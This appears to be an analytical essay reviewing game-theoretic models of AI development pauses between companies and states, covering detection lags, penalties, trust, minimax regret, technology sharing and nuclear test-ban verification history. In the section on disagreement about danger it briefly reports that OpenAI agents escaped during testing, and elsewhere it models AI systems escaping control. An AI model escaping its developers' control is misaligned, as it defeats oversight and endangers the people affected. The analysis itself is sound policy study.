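*B*(*L*) = ∫₀^*L* e^(−(*r* − α + β*g*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s* + e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_*L*^∞ e^(−(*r* − α + β)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s*.

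Here Λ(*s*) is the total hazard up to time *s*, so e^(−Λ(*s*)) is the chance that no disaster has happened by then. The first integral covers the period in which the cheater's products improve at full speed and the rival's only at speed *g*. The second covers the period in which both improve at full speed, but the cheater's lead multiplies its profits by e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) for as long as the companies survive.

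Time in this formula starts when the cheater releases its first forbidden model. The rival sees the model at once and begins to race, but its own faster models take another *L* to reach customers. A long lag therefore helps the cheater in two ways, by hiding the violation and by slowing the rival's response.

Whether pacing can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may be rising. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 distinguishes three cases.

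| Effective hazard | Can both companies keep pacing? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| At least (1 − *g*)(α − β), with the actual hazard always below (1 − *g*)α | Only if *L* is at most *L**, the lag at which *B*(*L**) = *P*(0) |
| At least (1 − *g*)α | Yes, however long the lag |

The lower boundary, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that the companies get if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, they would rather race together, so they have no reason to agree to pace. The upper boundary, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra growth that a company gets by racing while its rival paces forever. If the effective hazard is at least that large, a company does not gain by cheating even if nobody ever finds out.

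Between the boundaries, the threat of a race keeps both companies in the agreement. Each company paces until it sees the other depart from it, and then races for ever. The threat is believable because the injured company would want to race anyway. The profit it would lose by falling one unit of capability behind outweighs the reduction in danger. It therefore does not face Iklé's "double sacrifice", in which the injured party must hurt itself to punish the violator. The proposition does not settle the case where the effective hazard is between the boundaries but the actual hazard eventually rises above the upper one.

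### A worked case with constant hazard

Let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own illustrations, and suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. With a hazard of 0.9, the formula for cheating reduces to

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an open race from a level start. Its value rises with the lag and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at the critical lag of *L* = 0.61. Even if the rival never noticed, cheating would be worth only 0.4167, about 4% more than pacing. With a hazard of 0.6, the value of cheating is 0.4762 − 0.0916e^(−2.1*L*), and the critical lag is only 0.09.

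| Hazard | Chance of disaster within one unit of time above the threshold | Critical lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 61% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 63% | No limit |

Greater danger lengthens the critical lag because the cheater is exposed to it too. A disaster would end the profits that make the cheater's lead valuable. The expected time before a disaster is 1.7 units at a hazard of 0.6 but only 1.1 at 0.9, so a longer lag is worth less to the cheater at the higher hazard.

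Inspectors still cannot relax when AI becomes more dangerous. Greater danger makes a rational company less willing to cheat, so the critical lag gets longer. But it also shortens the time to significance, which leaves less time to stop a company that cheats anyway.

Faster progress on safety also helps. At a hazard of 0.6, the critical lag increases from 0.09 to 0.28 if the threshold rises at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5, because the companies give up less growth by pacing and a cheater builds its lead more slowly.

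These lags are measured in units of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability, and the length of that time depends on how the other numbers are interpreted. If the discount rate of 3 per unit corresponds to the factor of 0.97 a month used earlier, a unit is about 98 months, the critical lag of 0.61 is five years, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster a year. Suppose instead that a racing company would double its profits every year if its rival stood still. A unit is then 2.9 years, and the same critical lag is 21 months. The model shows what makes the lag longer or shorter, but negotiators would need to estimate all these rates before they could use it to set a deadline.

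### More companies and less predictable discovery

An agreement between leading AI developers would have more than two members, and adding members can shorten the longest detection delay at which complying is still worthwhile. In a simple version of the repeated game, *n* companies share the benefits of complying equally, a cheater takes all the benefits until it is discovered, and the agreement then collapses, leaving everyone with nothing. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if δ^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. If δ is 0.97 a month, the longest delay that meets this condition is about 23 months for two companies, seven for five, and between three and four for ten. Real cheaters would not take everything, but each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose.

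Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a related effect in a model without an agreement. When they divide the same total resources among more companies, the companies spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Both results suggest that the lag Fudenberg and Koh calculate for two companies would be too long for five or six.

The fixed lag is another simplification. In the repeated game, uncertainty about the lag makes cheating less attractive if the average stays the same. Suppose discovery is equally likely to come after one month or after 45, an average of 23. The average weight that B gives to what happens after discovery is then 0.61, well above the 0.5 needed for it to comply. If B knew the lag would be 23 months, the weight would be just below 0.5. Early discovery hurts B a lot, while the extra months before a late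 discovery benefit it comparatively little because it discounts the future.

The same uncertainty is bad for company A, because half of all violations would stay secret for nearly four years. The calculation also leaves out the larger lead that B would build in that time. If a long enough lead could be decisive, B might be willing to take the gamble.

A might never discover some violations. If A responds nine months after the start of any violation it does discover, and B gains no lasting head start, B complies as long as its chance of never being caught is no more than about a third. With the head start that makes racing worth 2.5 a month, a nine-month delay is too long to deter B even if discovery is certain.

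In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two countries in which evidence of a violation arrives at random. The injured country can save its position only if the evidence arrives within a certain window. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery within the window is at least (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*), the ratio from the repeated game. In Gan's example the payoffs are *t* = 3.2, *c* = 2.5 and *p* = 1, so a 32% chance is enough.

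With a 12-month window, inspectors could meet that target even if they took 31 months on average to find a violation. The agreement would deter cheating, but a secret project would still succeed 68% of the time, so verification would be far from adequate.

The window in Gan's model also shrinks. Both countries go on installing chips during the pause, so a secret project started later catches up with the frozen leader sooner. A project started at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one started after a year needs 8.6, and one started after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more, and eventually the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. In the example, this happens in month 19 of the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 32,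 while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the shrinking window is another reason to keep shortening the detection deadline, particularly if an agreement does not cap the number of chips.

A cheater can also lengthen the lag. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies must release every model on schedule, but B could keep its best model internal for longer and use it for research. It would lose some revenue but gain more time in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag, since rivals would no longer have to wait for a release.

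### Penalties beyond renewed racing

The only punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that the rival starts racing again. This may be realistic for a pact between companies. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, warns that antitrust law might condemn an agreement between AI companies to pause. If the pact were illegal, A could hardly ask a court to fine B for breaking it. The vitamin producers were in the same position, and their main threat was a return to competition.

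If a government enforced the pact, even a moderate fine would help. In the repeated game with the larger head start, a one-off fine of 13, a little more than B earns in four months of complying, would raise the longest delay at which cheating doesn't pay from 7 months to 12. Raising that delay to 23 months would take a fine of about 51, or 17 months of earnings. The fine has to grow quickly with the delay because the cheater gains more before detection and discounts the later punishment more heavily.

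Taking away the lead would also help. Suppose the rival gets immediate access to everything the cheater has developed when the cheater's first forbidden model appears, so that the two are level again. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the critical lag rises from 0.61 to 1.06, and with a hazard of 0.6 it more than triples, from 0.09 to 0.31. However, sharing, like catching up, would leave two companies with a dangerous model.

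### Disagreement about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know the hazard. Real AI companies disagree about it, and an agreement has to hold for the least worried of them. Suppose the lag is 0.3 and the true hazard is 0.9. A company that knows this values cheating at 0.38 and pacing at 0.4, so it complies. A company that believes the hazard is 0.6 values cheating at 0.43 and breaks the agreement. Cheating is against its own interests, and it exposes its rival to the disaster too. No lag would be short enough to deter a company that believes the hazard is below 0.5.

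Persuading the sceptics might therefore strengthen an agreement as much as faster inspection would. Shared safety tests could help if the companies trusted the results, but a company that stands to gain from a low estimate has a reason to doubt them.

The model also leaves out danger from internal models, although OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July. If a forbidden model were dangerous as soon as it existed, the cheater would run the risk for a time *L* before earning anything from it. With a hazard of either 0.6 or 0.9, a company that raced throughout would then do worse than one that paced, however long the lag. But internal models can bring early benefits, especially if they speed up research, which would make cheating more attractive again. Without estimates of both effects, it is hard to say whether omitting them makes the critical lag too short or too long.

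Extreme danger can even weaken an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company above the threshold is as dangerous as two at the same level, so a cheater is no safer racing alone. In Gan's model, a race between two countries can be more dangerous than a secret project by one. When Gan gives an immediate race an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather tolerate the other's cheating than restart its own programme. The leader's threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the cheater. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

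These models differ on whether fear of a disaster can deter cheating in place of fear of a response. It can if the cheater is frightened enough of its own project. But if the cheater expects to manage the danger as long as nobody else joins in, the injured party's fear helps the cheater by discouraging the injured party from joining in.

### Why a short lag is not enough

Even with a lag well below the critical value, the companies may race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own plan. If B is going to race whatever happens, A would lose profits by slowing down and would not reduce the danger, because B sets the frontier. Joint racing is also an equilibrium in Gan's model.

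One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which has no lag, shows how little a company can achieve by slowing down first. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the other values are those of the worked case. If a company with a small lead paced until its rival caught up and then raced, while the rival raced throughout, it would earn 0.3396. Racing from the start would earn it 0.3448. The difference is small, but enough to keep a profit-maximizing company from slowing down. If both companies started level and paced together, each would earn 0.4, about 16% more than from racing.

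Fast detection therefore makes it possible to keep an agreement, but the companies still have to reach one and expect each other to start complying at the same time. That is harder if they cannot tell whether a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a company that stops can never restart, a delay in seeing the other stop leads to a war of attrition, in which each company continues in the hope that the other will stop first.

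## When the rival may never stop, or a lead may be permanent

Once a pact is in force, it is mildly reassuring when inspectors find nothing, because the rival is then more likely to be complying. But when two companies have been racing, a lack of news means little, because the rival may still be racing or may have stopped last month without the news having arrived. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) is about companies in this position. Each waits for evidence that the other has complied, whereas companies A and B were looking for evidence of a breach.

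### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

Two companies advance at the same speed. Either can stop, but a company that stops can never restart. While either continues, there is a hazard λ of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The danger here comes from developing new AI models rather than using them. Once both companies have stopped, the danger is gone and each keeps earning from what it has already built. As in the previous section, α and β are the rates at which a company's profits respond to its own progress and its rival's, and *r* is its discount rate.

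If each company saw the other's decisions at once, both would stop when the hazard reached α. A company whose rival has stopped level with it gains from continuing only while α exceeds the hazard, and each company knows that if it stops at that point, the other will see this and stop too. Suppose α is 0.5 a year and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year. Both companies would then stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches 0.5.

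In reality the news takes time. Fudenberg and Koh assume a random lag with a mean of 1/ω, so ω = 2 a year means an average of six months. During the lag, the company that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the lag is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If it is short, the companies stop soon after the point at which they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot is at most

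1/ω + eΛ/[κ(ω − ω₀)], where ω₀ = eΛ(*r* + Λ)/κ.

Here κ is the lowest rate at which a rival's progress erodes profits once the companies have passed that point, and Λ is the highest combined rate of hazard and erosion. The limit applies only when ω is above ω₀. A company that holds out longer than its rival gains only a little extra progress during the lag, while every month that both continue harms them both.

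Their main numerical example has *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, taken here as rates per year. The hazard is constant and already higher than α, so each company would like to stop immediately if the other did. Racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. With these values, the formula applies only to mean lags of less than about 20 days. It limits the expected overshoot to five months if the mean lag is a week, and to 15 days if it is a day. These limits are for the worst equilibrium, and the companies may stop sooner. Even with much slower news, they stop eventually, provided that the mean lag is under 15 years and each is sure that the other is rational.

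### Stopping first and stopping together

That certainty is hard to get, so Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. It might be a company that dismisses the danger, or one whose government has ordered it to win. Here, "trust" is the probability *p* that the rival is not of this type, and the corresponding odds are ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The table gives what a company can expect in the example, as a multiple of its current annual profit.

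| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | *R* = 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | *U* = 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A company can stop first, without knowing what its rival will do, and hope that the rival follows when the news arrives. Against a rational rival this is worth *F* = *U* + ω(10 − *U*)/(ω + 1.35), which rises as news gets faster. The company is willing to stop first if

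ℓ ≥ (*R* − *U*)/(*F* − *R*).

Alternatively, the two can agree to stop together on a known date. The temptation is then to race on past the date and stop only after seeing that the rival really has stopped. Against a rival that keeps its word, waiting in this way is worth *W* = 10(ω + 0.1)/(ω + 0.6), which also rises as news gets faster. The company keeps to the date if

ℓ ≥ (*R* − *U*)/(10 − *W*).

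The numerators are the same 0.44, which is what a company loses by stopping when its rival never will. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because the rival follows sooner, but it also undermines stopping together, since a company then loses little by waiting for confirmation. The last column of the table shows the result for companies with odds of 0.09, or trust of about 8.3%.

| Mean lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
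|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | They may stop together or race |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | They race until disaster |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | They race until disaster |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One may stop first |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% | One may stop first |

With a mean lag of four years, stopping on the agreed date is worth 1.51 and waiting for confirmation is worth 1.42, so a company keeps its word. With a lag of two years, waiting is worth 1.53, so each company waits for the other, neither stops, and the race continues. Waiting becomes the better choice when the lag falls below about 28 months, but being the first to stop is better than racing only when the lag is below about 6.7 months. Between those two lags, the companies have lost their only way of stopping because monitoring has improved, but it has not improved enough to give them another.

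Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the middle zone, rational companies may stop immediately or never. With high trust, a company would rather stop first than race for ever, and the probability that two rational companies never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed to stop first to the actual odds. At a lag of six months, this limit is 0.7% if trust is 50% and 12% if trust is 20%. If trust is 8.3%, just above the threshold, the limit is 90%, so the faster news has made an early stop possible but not likely.

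These trust levels are low because racing is extremely dangerous in the example. Even so, if trust is below 4.7%, no detection is fast enough. With a hazard of 0.6 a year instead of 1, that minimum rises to 13%. In the original example, faster news does no harm if trust is above about 12%, because stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the model in his newsletter that a slowdown needs both information-sharing and tools for checking the information (Clark, *Import AI 468*). Timing also matters, because if inspectors inside both companies shut down both projects at the same time, neither company could keep racing while it waited for news of the other.

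Assuming that a company can never restart makes stopping look riskier than it usually is. If A halted a training run and B did not follow, A could resume after a few months. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could support an even earlier stop, though they could also sustain longer races. Their assumption that stopping ends the danger is more worrying. If the models already in use remain dangerous, stopping removes only the growth in the hazard. A company would then stop when α is no more than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing, so a severe but constant hazard would give it no reason to stop.

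### If a secret lead ends the game

The repeated game in the previous section assumed that A could always respond eventually. But B might use its head start to gain a permanent advantage before A learned of it. Suppose the agreement is worth *S* to B, a decisive lead is worth *V*, and a secret project has a probability *q* of reaching one before anybody responds. If the project fails, B pays a penalty *L*. With the value of the agreement included, the penalty formula from step three becomes

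*L* ≥ (*qV* − *S*)/(1 − *q*).

With *V* = 100 and *S* = 10, the penalty has to be 12.5 if *q* is 20%, 80 if *q* is 50%, and 800 if *q* is 90%. As *q* approaches certainty, no finite penalty is large enough, because nobody will be left to impose it. The critical lag then depends mainly on how long a decisive lead takes to build, and the pact can deter B only if it can stop B in time.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pushes this objection further. It argues that no rational government can pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. It assumes that cooperation in a repeated game requires a positive probability that the game never ends, which a race to superintelligence would not have. Cooperation does not require this. An agreement with a constant 3% chance of collapsing each month is certain to end one day, yet in the earlier example B complied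 with it as long as A's response came within 11 months. A footnote to the essay accepts that cooperation can survive random endings, but says this race is different because a player can choose to end it and is rewarded for doing so. That argument is better, and the formula above describes it.

The essay also claims that no monitoring can reveal a violation in time, because a secret project could look exactly like safety research or ordinary software development until it succeeded. This is plausible if the violation is letting AI do more research than allowed, but much less so if it is a training run on 100,000 chips. When a reader suggested restricting chip factories and data centres, the author agreed that these are easier to check but replied that the decisive threshold is capability, which better methods might reach with fewer chips. This is a reason to lower the caps over time, but it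 doesn't show that checking them is useless.

### Choosing by the worst regret

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a government should use minimax regret because nobody can estimate the chance of secret cheating. For each option, the government works out how much worse the outcome would be than under the best choice in each possible state of the world. That difference is the regret, and the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The essay concludes that this rule favors cheating, because the regret of pausing while a rival secretly wins is enormous, while the regret of getting caught is finite.

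The next table uses invented numbers. In its first column, a government that complies loses to a rival that cheats. The essay has no equivalent of the last column.

| | Secret project wins | Secret project is caught | Secret project escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from complying | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff from cheating | 100 | −20 | −100 |
| Regret of complying | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of cheating | 0 | 30 | 110 |

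On the first two columns alone, the largest regret is 100 for complying and 30 for cheating, so the rule recommends cheating. It would recommend cheating even if a secret project had only one chance in a thousand of winning. A government that weighed the outcomes by their probabilities would comply unless that chance was above 23%.

The essay's defence is that no evidence can narrow the range in which the probabilities lie, but the rule's recommendation depends on how wide that range is. Suppose inspections could establish that a secret project's chance of winning is between zero and 40%. The largest expected regret would then be 22 for complying and still 30 for cheating, so the same rule would recommend complying. It would recommend cheating only if the upper limit were above 46%. With a prize of 10,000 instead of 100, the upper limit would have to be below 0.6% for the rule to recommend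 complying. The argument for cheating therefore needs either an extremely large prize or inspections that reveal almost nothing, and the essay assumes both.

Adding the last column reverses the recommendation again, because cheating now has the larger regret. A reader raised this point in a comment on the essay, noting that a violator that loses control of its own system loses too, and may have nothing to gain by going first. The author conceded that the argument assumes winning is worth having, and that this risk makes winning a lottery. In the penalty formula, a 40% chance that the winner suffers a disaster worth −100 cuts the value of a decisive lead from 100 to 20. The penalty needed at *q* = 90% then falls from 800 to 80, and at *q* = 50% no penalty is needed.

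None of this makes minimax regret a good guide to whether to comply. If subordination to a rival were worth −50 instead of 0, the rule would again favour cheating. Its result depends entirely on which extreme outcome looks worst, and governments disagree about that. The concern about who would cheat is harder to answer. A pause would leave AI development to the actors least worried about disaster. The risk they would run does not deter them, so the pact has to rely on finding their projects in time.

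### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, focus on the violator's own risk. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, in which case both states lose *C*. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* can be greater than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, so it gets nothing when *W* = 1.

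Racing improves the odds of winning. Between equal states, one that races while the other pauses raises its chance from 50% to 82%, if the outcome depends closely on capability. Whether that is worth a 15% risk depends on *C*. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning if both do the same and *s* is the 85% chance that racing does not end in disaster. *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and σ measures how uncertain it is that the more capable state will win. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state pauses even if its rival races. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

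| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Frontrunner pauses if laggard does | Laggard pauses if frontrunner does | Frontrunner pauses regardless | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, so *C* = 2. If the states are equal, they are in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. With a lead of 0.1, they are in Preemption, where both race. With a lead of 0.2, they are in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and the laggard races because racing is its only chance to win. If *C* were 20, the states would be in Safe Harmony in all three cases, and both would pause whatever the other did.

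This contradicts the claim that no rational state could pause, since a state may prefer a moratorium even when the winner takes everything and nobody punishes a cheat. But the conditions are demanding, because the states choose only once and do not learn of each other's choices. Roussel and colleagues also leave out verification, which matters in the Trust world because a state there will pause only if it has some reason to believe that its rival is pausing. The result also depends heavily on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

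Each government's belief about the danger drives the decision, and Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that concern is growing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an account by the Chair Ethics and AI at their university, KU Leuven, acknowledges that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the gains from racing to outweigh the dangers. Public concern is also weak evidence about *C*, because leaders can be more worried about losing than about AI even when the population is worried about AI.

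*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives a more pessimistic analysis of the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It starts with a single round between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Others have proposed sabotage as a way to enforce restraint, but in this model both sides use it to compete.

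Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a first strike, and finds that each makes matters worse. Only accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In a second RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon likewise expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination is based on common knowledge of the global risks. For the risks to be common knowledge, each government has to see the danger, know that the other sees it, and know that the other knows this.

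### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively suggests that the United States and China could develop AI jointly, so that neither crosses the threshold alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, sharing the benefits would help by reducing *W*. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost of disaster at which equal states are willing to pause together, from 1.6 to 0.8.

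Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out a bargain of this kind in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two states accumulate AI knowledge, and each discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that settles the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

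The size of the gap often determines whether the deal holds. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking, while a leader three ahead prefers to keep everything because it has little to fear. The deal also needs high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in each period, no gap worked, since the leader no longer cared enough about losing to give something up for safety from competition.

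Paying the laggard not to compete can fail where sharing technology succeeds. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, and eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten it, so the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens. The leader foresees that too and stops paying earlier still, and so on until neither side has a reason to make the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

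The bargain can survive even if one side cannot verify the other's compliance. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader learns of it only if an accident reveals it. For some parameter values the laggard still complies, because the breakthrough is far off or accidents are harmful, and it receives the leader's discoveries without doing the research itself. For others it cheats, and the leader never agrees to share. In a separate extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one item on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager did not combine the two extensions, so the draft does not show that a deal could survive if neither side could check the other.

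They compare the bargain to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Those countries had insisted on the exchange, and several were close enough to a bomb that Washington and Moscow took them seriously. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek a bomb. Sharing AI research carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because the same methods often serve both safe and dangerous systems.

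A more basic limitation of the bargain as a way of pacing AI is that only the laggard stops, while the leader continues towards transformative AI with no limit on its speed. There are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. But a government worried about losing to its rival would gain little from the deal if it were the laggard, and one worried about uncontrollable AI would still have to trust the leader to be cautious.

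### Whether rivals should be close or far apart

The models conflict on what gap between the parties best supports an agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause requires the least fear of disaster when the states are level, because any gap gives the laggard more to gain by racing. In Stafford and Trager's model, an agreement often requires a moderate gap. In Gan's model, where two countries pause and monitor each other, similarity makes cheating harder to deter. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between equals, Gan's agreement holds only if a violator would need at least 6.9 months to open a decisive lead.

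Much of this conflict arises because the models differ in whether a party can respond after its rival cheats. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can't respond, so only the fear of disaster restrains a laggard, and the state furthest behind has the least to lose by risking it. In Gan's model, countries can respond if they detect the cheating in time, but they have less time when the rival starts close to them. Gan's assumption is more realistic for an agreement with inspections, so near-equals such as the leading AI companies are harder to hold to a pact than one might expect from their similar positions.

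## How much certainty to demand, and what inspection gives away

Nitze's formula requires detection in time for an effective response. Since detection is never certain, the parties still have to choose how likely it must be. Catching nine violations in ten within nine months is safer than catching three in ten, but inspectors have to see much more, including some things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

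### Deterring the violator and reassuring the complier

The penalty formula from step three linked a violator's gain *G*, its penalty *L* and the chance *p* of a timely response. Solved for *p*, it shows that cheating does not pay company B when

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If B would gain 30 by cheating successfully and lose 70 if discovered, a 30% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If B would lose only 10, the chance has to be 75%.

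A makes a different calculation, because it is deciding whether the pact is better than no pact. Suppose A is better off by 10 if B complies and worse off by 100 if B cheats and A responds too late. If B cheats and A responds in time, A is where it would have been without a pact. When A puts the chance that B will cheat at *c*, the pact is worth joining if

10(1 − *c*) ≥ 100*c*(1 − *p*).

| A's estimate of the chance that B will cheat | Chance of a timely response that A needs |
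|---|---|
| 5% | Any |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% |

If A were sure that B had calculated its payoffs correctly, a 30% chance of detection would satisfy both of them. But B's managers may overrate their ability to hide a project, or value a lead at far more than 30. At *p* = 30%, A gains from the pact only if it thinks B is less than one-eighth likely to cheat. If A thinks B is as likely to cheat as not, it needs *p* = 90%. Krass's test-ban example also uses 30% and 90%. The quarterly inspections in step two would catch 87.5% of violations within nine months, which is ample for deterrence but slightly below the 90% that a suspicious A needs.

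In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a former under secretary of the US Air Force, describes the two aims as deterring would-be violators and reassuring those who comply. She thinks an imperfect system should be judged by whether it makes a country more or less secure than having no system. A's inequality makes the same comparison, and the result depends mostly on *c*, which no instrument can measure.

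### Three inspections or seven

Governments faced this choice in the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven.

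In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But they could not say how many of the remaining doubtful cases inspectors would have to visit. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and recognized every test site they visited, their chances of finding a test would be as follows.

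| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would do better than this by going to the most suspicious places first, but the table still shows what the dispute was about. Seven inspections would hardly deter a government that needed only one test, since its loss on discovery would have to be 13 times its gain to deter it. Against a programme of ten tests, seven inspections would deter cheating even if the loss were slightly smaller than the gain, while three would require a loss 2.7 times the gain. Whether three was too few therefore depended on how many secret tests would matter militarily and how much Moscow feared exposure.

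Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the record supports him. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 account in The Harvard Crimson, reports that the American demand fell from 10–12 to 10 and then to seven within weeks of the Soviet offer. Kennedy would have considered six or even five. The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had already offered. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, recounts that the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away thinking Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

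American officials also wanted different things from the talks. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would have settled for an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country faced more risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that only energetic testing could keep American weapons superior. They objected to the ban itself, so no number of inspections could answer their objection.

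In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing became routine. Chayes thinks the world might have had a complete ban if the United States had accepted fewer inspections. That is possible, since the Soviet offer stood for about seven months, but the two sides had also not agreed on how inspectors would work.

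### Who decides what is adequate

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) found that governments agree on verification when influential people at home and abroad want the accord and believe that workable verification will not cost too much. She argues that efforts fail because verification itself creates chances to cheat or spy when each side checks the other as an adversary, and because opponents of an agreement exploit those difficulties to block it.

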